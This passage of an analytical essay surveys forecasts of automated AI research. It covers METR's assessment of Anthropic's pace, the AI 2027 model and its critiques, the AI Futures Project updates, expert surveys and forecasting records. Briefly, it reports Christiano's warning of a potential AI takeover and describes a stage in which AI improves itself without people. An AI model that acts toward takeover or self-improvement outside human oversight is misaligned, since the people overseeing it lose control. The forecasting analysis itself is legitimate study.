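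A few days before METR's report, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra concluded from METR's public report that the company had already met it.

Her reading is plausible, but METR did not measure quite what the policy describes. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while the AECI covers tasks computers can grade. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, but METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic progressed faster during part of that period, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's. The AECI's central estimate is already slightly below 2, so a small correction could matter.

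The rest of the wording makes the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic does not have to observe a doubling if it expects one, and the link to AI only has to be plausible. METR's guess of 80% easily satisfies that second condition, and a share closer to half would too. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether overall progress has doubled, and Anthropic comes close to conceding that point when it says it may imminently meet the definition. Anthropic has to decide for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish an analysis of its pace, including where it stands against the policy.

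The timing of the assessment also invites suspicion. METR's report appeared about two weeks before the date Anthropic had set for its share offering, and a company whose products help to improve themselves is attractive to investors. McCandlish replied that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic still had an interest in the result, but other evidence counts against the idea that it was inflating its numbers. In August, when a dramatic claim would also have helped to attract investors, Anthropic's public report gave a more modest impression than its private one. The finding also brings the company closer to obligations under its own policy and gives governments a reason to regulate it.

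Readers may also question the critics' motives. Holtz and Ball work for a company that competes with Anthropic for customers and researchers, and Krier works for another. But readers can check their main arguments without trusting their motives, because the redactions and the growth in computing power are documented.

### Which sceptical claims survive

METR's study weakens the claim that AI's help for researchers has had no visible effect on the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. His upper figure is the bottom of the range METR considers likely. The study does not refute Naam's view that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but how far the loop falls short now looks less certain.

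It also weakens the suspicion that the apparent speed-up in METR's time horizons was only a measurement problem. The newsletter Understanding AI raised this possibility earlier in 2026 because METR's suite had so few hard tasks. The AECI draws on other tests and also shows faster progress. But both measures rely on tasks that are easy to grade. If companies have become much better at training models for such tasks, both would show an acceleration that does not extend to other work.

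There is much less evidence that the acceleration has spread beyond Anthropic. Google DeepMind's internal index rose about 30% faster after April 2026, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Epoch AI estimates that the best publicly known score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, no faster than the rate it measured up to the end of 2025. If all the leading companies had doubled their pace in October 2025 and released their models promptly, the average since September 2024 should have risen to more than 20 points a year. Unreleased models could explain the difference, and Anthropic's rivals have presumably trained some too. But nobody outside those companies has examined their data as METR examined Anthropic's, so a forecaster should not assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

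The objection that AI cannot yet do open-ended research also still holds. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments competently but chose poor ones. If people still make the important choices, a laboratory can double its pace without being close to an automated AI researcher. Anyone who thought AI could not speed up progress substantially until it replaced researchers was wrong, but may still be right that replacing them is a long way off.

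Finally, the study does not establish that the acceleration is compounding. The figure of 1.9 describes a single faster slope for the whole year. Compounding would require the slope to keep rising, and a few models from one summer are not enough to show that. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

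The next year of scores could help show whether the acceleration is temporary, lasting or compounding. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year during the baseline period and about 30 in the year to October 2026. If the past year was a temporary burst, the gain by October 2027 should fall back towards 15 points. If the faster pace lasts without compounding, the gain should be about 30 again. If the pace doubles again, the gain should be about 60. That difference would be large enough to show up even in a noisy index, provided that Anthropic still has tests hard enough to measure it.

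## How AI 2027 and later models produce their dates

METR's assessment measures a change of pace, and forecasters need a model to turn a pace into a date. The best-known model is behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the single most likely year. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI might arrive decades late but could not arrive before 2025. The essay suggests reading the story as a scenario at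 about the 80th percentile for speed.

### From a 15-minute horizon to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this automated coder for each of its research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

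The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. This doubling time is between the 7 months METR had measured for the period since 2019 and the 3.5 months for the period since 2024. It is also close to METR's later figure of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023.

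Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, with an 80% range from 16 hours to two years. Eli Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers, so his ten years allows for a twentyfold gap between METR's tasks and the job. Naam's later *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests a gap of 33 to 41 times, which would make Lifland's allowance somewhat small. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is shorter than even the six months Lifland thought enough for real work.

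Lifland and Jurkovic then make two smaller adjustments, adding four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough and subtracting about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The forecasters also assigned probabilities to different shapes of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

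Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. The second then takes 3.6 months and the third 3.2. The time for n doublings is:

time = 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The model's first doubling takes 4.5 months, so its limit is 45 months and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

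The next table uses the forecasters' central values, starts in March 2025 and leaves out the smaller adjustments.

| Each doubling takes | Date for Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Date for Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more time than the last | February 2031 | March 2039 |
| The same time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With steady doublings, this puts their dates more than two years apart, but on the accelerating curve the difference is only eight months. The choice of curve can therefore remove much of a disagreement that evidence about the required horizon should resolve.

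Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for taking the accelerating curve seriously. METR's trend had been faster since 2024, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They acknowledged that the second reason might not apply to AI. They also doubted that time horizons would ever become infinite, since even people fail more often on longer tasks.

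### Help from AI, and the gap between tests and work

The model also assumes that AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder, so even its "steady" curve bends upward. If a is the present speed-up of software research, b is the speed-up at the milestone and f is the fraction of the way there, the intended formula was:

speed-up = 1 + (a − 1) × ((b − 1)/(a − 1))^f

With a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, this gives 1.87 at the halfway point. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that their code had left out the subtraction and addition of 1, so it gave 3.06 instead. The mistake moved the model's median by about nine months.

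Their second method, which they considered better, starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which METR had timed human experts. It then adds the months needed, at 2024's pace of progress, to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | What AI has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
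|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | Code bases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | A vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several code bases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
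| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of central estimates | | 42.5 months | 32.6 months | 74.6 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for the time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other five gaps. On those two gaps, FutureSearch and Lifland almost agree, at about 26 and 25 months. Nearly all of the 32-month difference between their totals comes from the other five, which the forecasters had to estimate mostly by judgement.

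For both methods, a program draws a value for each input from the forecaster's range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates. Lifland's median was 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second, but the second method's 80% range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. The forecasters then adjusted for wars, government action and other things the model omits. Their final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

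### titotal's criticism

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique focused on the model's accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on the same date however weak AI is at the start. A Reddit user had found that replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds left the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, although it moved the median to 2035. This 60-billion-fold cut delays the milestone by only eight months on the accelerating curve alone, with Lifland's central values.

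The original model also assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. At 5%, Lifland's ten-year horizon arrives in June 2029, and at 15% it arrives in July 2027. For a forecaster who cannot rule out either rate, the simulation left out almost two years of uncertainty.

Very different forecasts fit METR's data about equally well. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to its 11 points, each with three adjustable numbers. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters' central curves matched the historical data less well than titotal's, especially once the program added the help from AI.

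titotal also ran that part of the model backward. It implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The mistake disclosed in December probably explains much of this mismatch, because the faulty formula lets the speed-up fall below 1 in the past and the intended formula does not.

The second method was no better. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by hand. Jurkovic's range began in August 2025, months before the fitted curve reached the target. A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which people used to check whether new AI models were on schedule, did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed this and, after comparing the graph with simulations, agreed that it was unrepresentative.

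Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised corrections. They removed one argument that supported the opposite conclusion, since companies had been releasing models sooner after training, which makes progress in released models look faster than progress in the laboratory. But they maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build something better. Lifland at first said the critique would not move his median significantly, then wrote that the resulting changes might.

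titotal declined to offer another model and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. That is a reasonable response to a bad model, but people who have to make plans still need some idea of which dates are likely. The critique does show that the model could not support a date as precise as 2027. It does not show that early dates are implausible. Of six curves that titotal drew to illustrate the range of possible stories, five reached even Lifland's ten-year horizon by 2035, although titotal endorsed none of them and most assumed that current trends would continue.

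### Newman's case for ordinary delay

The software engineer Steve Newman objected more to the forecasts' picture of research than to their curves. Building a better model involves many activities besides inventing algorithms, and the benchmarks behind the forecasts mainly cover neat, self-contained tasks. Suppose AI becomes far better than people at 150 of 200 activities and moderately better at 40, but barely helps with the last ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

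He also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that a project always takes longer than expected, even when the planner allows for Hofstadter's law. A forecast that splits a huge project into a few milestones and estimates the time each will take will probably miss some of the difficulties.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that Newman's ten hard-to-automate activities cannot exist once AI is better than the best researchers at everything, which is how *AI 2027* defines its later milestones. Only computing power for experiments could still limit progress at that point, he argued. Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones, and his argument shifted to how long AI takes to reach them. It still has force there, because the date depends on the hardest activity to automate.

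The *AI 2027* team accepted that its forecasts resemble project plans and probably share their usual bias towards optimism. One of the model's authors argued against correcting much for this bias because his own forecasts had been moving earlier. His median for AI that matches people generally went from around 2060 to about 2031 in the three years to 2025, so allowing for more delay would have put his earlier forecast even further from his later one. This shows only that his views changed, because the milestone had not yet been reached.

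### The successor model and its three anchors

In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland responded to other feedback by adding uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and letting it begin later in many simulations. His medians under the two methods moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030.

A more thorough revision followed in December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, its research taste (the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results) improves until it matches the best human researcher's. The project calls AI at this level a "superhuman AI researcher", its version of an automated AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without people, and progress either speeds up or fizzles out, depending on whether AI's research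 taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The model now ties the time horizon to "effective compute", which is training computing power adjusted for better software, rather than to the calendar alone. The forecast date moves later if the supply of chips, money or people grows more slowly, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

Time horizons remained a weak anchor because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two others. Their favourite was coding uplift, and they assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially:

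waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Reaching that level takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. By comparison, Lifland's original range for the required time horizon spanned almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at 4.5 months each.

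Uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong model and got a doubling time of 3.5 months, then chose 5 because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. At 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. He reasoned that a constant bias in the surveys would not matter much, but the bias has probably grown.

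The third anchor is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and each forecaster guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it is the least direct of the three anchors.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because one person chose the uncertain numbers for all three. The forecasters tried to choose their numbers before looking at the results, but they admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

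### What moved the medians

| Published | Milestone | Change in median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two methods: 2027 to 2029, and 2028 to 2030 | Changed assumptions |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model: 2027–2028 to 2032 | Changed assumptions about how much AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | New data, and a lower requirement from Kokotajlo |
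| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New anchors and small changes to assumptions |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 to 2027. Lifland: about 2030 to 2027 | New data from METR |

In December 2025 the forecasters attributed their largest shift more to improvements in the model than to new evidence. They now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he adjusted it by hand to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data.

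*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported mostly new data. METR had released its larger task suite and measured newer models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 15 months less under Kokotajlo's new estimate.

But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months. He based the change on his judgement of one model, and no measurement linked a one-year horizon to the milestone. The change may also count the same evidence twice, because the trend already included Opus 4.6's time horizon. It makes sense only if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon had led him to expect.

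The August update barely moved the dates, but it changed what they mean. The group had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they did not. From then on, the group based every date on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown would therefore put the milestones later, even if they accept the rest of the model.

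Kokotajlo also drew on a comparison of actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The AI Futures Project after METR's assessment

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every mental task arrives before 2028.

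They define a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Taken literally, this is a lower bar than making human researchers useless, since a company that met it might still make more progress with both.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speedup by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. If METR is right, the assumption that moved the group's dates back by years in December 2025 was badly wrong.

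They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
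| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The last method takes the 1.7 as given, so its date depends on simulations that the group had recently thought very unlikely. The date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. METR's estimate is also much less certain than this filter implies.

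A prior chance of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. To make the two possibilities equally likely, METR's result would have to be 24 times as probable if AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as it would be otherwise. An estimate with such a wide range is unlikely to be evidence that strong. But the 4% came from a model full of guesses, which Lifland and colleagues never trusted completely. The right conclusion is somewhere between keeping the old dates and accepting 1.7 as a fact. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so they don't yet know which of its assumptions to replace.

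The methods also use the same evidence. Staff surveys, Anthropic's ratings of its own automation and METR's assessment all describe one company, so six similar dates are much weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

### Cotra, Christiano and Mowshowitz

Cotra reached an earlier date with a simpler argument. She considers it a reasonable default that better models will speed researchers up more and more. If the speedup compounds in this way, her naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year of November 2026. That date depends mostly on the speedup compounding, and METR's data do not yet show whether it does.

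Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has forecast harm rather than a research milestone. Mother Jones quotes him, in his personal capacity, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano expects very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. "Reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%, so it isn't directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's odds.

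Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He argues that the companies had been describing this pace for months, so forecasters who needed METR to convince them should already have changed their dates. He also warns that small errors in the rate of an accelerating process produce large errors in the date.

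| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Development continues unchecked |
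| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, as a naive extrapolation | The acceleration compounds |
| Christiano | Mass-casualty disaster or overthrow of the government | "Reasonable chance" within six months | None in the quoted remark |

Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project differ less than their headlines suggest, since 45% and 55% would fit their respective statements. The forecasters are also far from independent. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for commenting on her essay, and she is married to Christiano. Kokotajlo used a private estimate from Greenblatt to set his own uplift figure. They all had the same public version of METR's assessment to work from.

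## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and their record

The forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 after METR's assessment are a small group who comment on one another's work. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people, and their best-known dates are decades later. Part of the difference is real disagreement about AI, and part arises because the surveys' best-known dates are for AI that can do nearly everything, not for AI that can do AI research.

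### What the panel's "2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest forecasts from LEAP, a panel that the institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year this would happen if it does. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

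The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like an even chance by that year. But the 2050 covers only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057.

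These figures are approximate because each is the product of two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 99% and, if it does come before then, the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 8% and 89%, with a median of 25%.

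The definition of AGI makes the date later still. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI company could automate its research long before one system met that standard in law, accounting and teaching too. A system the company kept for its own use would not count, because it would not be commercially available.

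Panelists also had to predict their colleagues' verdict, so someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it has arrived, should answer 2040. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after an error about an earlier, similarly framed question.

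One can infer little from "AGI in 2050" about the changes these experts expect. In the spring survey, they also gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI will affect society as much as agriculture did, or even as much as the rise of humans, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

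The median also hides a lot of disagreement among the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

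AI Impacts asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when every occupation will be fully automatable. They put the second date decades after the first. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks.

| Year of the answers | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
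| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and the questions may explain part of it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, that they can't easily imagine a machine doing. Whatever the cause, anyone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 as the view of AI researchers is mostly choosing one wording of the question over another.

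The 50% dates also leave out the chance of earlier arrival. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 if science continued without disruption. Someone who expected no such machines before the 2040s would have been far more confident than those researchers were.

How AI Impacts combines the answers also affects the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps, both of which require judgement. Analysts fit a probability curve to the few points each person supplies, then combine all the curves into one. Suppose four researchers out of ten give a 95% chance by 2042 and the other six give 20%. An averaged curve reaches 50% in 2042, although the median researcher gives only a 20% chance by then.

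AI Impacts' milestone should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, because "every task" appears to include physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out. Yet AI Impacts' 50% date is about 15 years earlier than the one calculated from the panel's answers. The two surveys asked different people at different times and combined the answers differently, so the gap doesn't show whether experts became more or less optimistic.

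In AI Impacts' survey series, the forecast date for AI to be able to do all tasks has moved earlier with each new wave, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. People who use new evidence well should not revise their forecasts in the same direction every time, because they could anticipate the next revision and make it now. Four waves with different respondents are a short record, but the pattern suggests researchers have been slow to adjust.

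A much smaller survey by the news site Cybernews defined AGI more loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. When asked about recursive self-improvement with little human intervention, 26.2% said it exists now and another 21.4% expected it within two years.

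Even with a random sample of 103, the margin of error on the 26.2% would be about 8 points either way. The bigger problem is that many of these respondents probably had in mind AI that helps human researchers, since RAND found no disclosed system that designs its own successors.

### Asking researchers about automation itself

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) address the subject more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but do not give a date. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

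That is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general think. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and the other 15 had published or presented on related subjects. Field alone devised the answer categories, and Claude sorted many of the participants' positions into them, so nobody knows how often a second person would have sorted them the same way.

The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons. Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes on research. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to what went wrong in the shadow evaluations a year later. Participants mentioned computing power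 as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One explanation is that company staff have seen up close how earlier objections failed. Another is that people who already expect automation are more likely to join these companies, whose investors reward big promises. Former employees could help distinguish between these explanations, since they have inside experience but no longer work for the companies. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them.

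Field and colleagues defined automated AI research broadly, to include any system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models clearly met this definition by late 2026, so a participant could have called automation likely without expecting AI to replace researchers. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and only a fifth expected them to release such models publicly, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that depend on public products.

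### Metaculus and the limits of a good score

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which the site then scores. Its community forecast is a median that gives recent predictions more weight, so it can respond to news within days, while AI Impacts took more than 18 months to publish its answers. But Metaculus's best-known question on general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car. An automated AI researcher does not need that skill, so neither the community's date nor the panel's 2050 is a forecast of automated research.

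Forecasters on such platforms have measurable skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. It also reports that on September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. These results come from questions that have clear answers within months, but most forecasts of automated research look years ahead.

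Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. Many forecasts of automated research are conditional in this way. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If a government does, no later event can show whether those dates were right.

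### Where forecasts were too low

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey of the panel conducted from November 20 to December 20, 2025. Panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years ahead of that forecast.

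The problem set is small and changes over time. According to a comment on the article, GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost 7 percentage points. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss, but it could explain part of it.

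Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best score of 53% on this benchmark by the end of 2025, which makes luck an even less plausible explanation. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026. On FrontierMath, he had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

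The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon failed even faster. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview. The institute reports its horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, though other accounts put it closer to four hours.

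The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days, slower than any of the rates METR had published in January. At 131 days per doubling, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of December, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted. He explains that forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his own forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. The panel's forecast a year later was still closer to the slow trend.

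The same experts gave an even chance that AI would reach a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Mythos's time horizon is 3.1 hours, so reaching 8 hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or six to nine months at METR's two slower rates. The median expert's date therefore requires progress on these tasks to slow sharply.

No group of forecasters is always the most accurate. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, but superforecasters were closer to the trend than experts on the 8-hour question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and subject experts' 2022 answers to 38 questions about AI and other risks. The questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally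 well overall.

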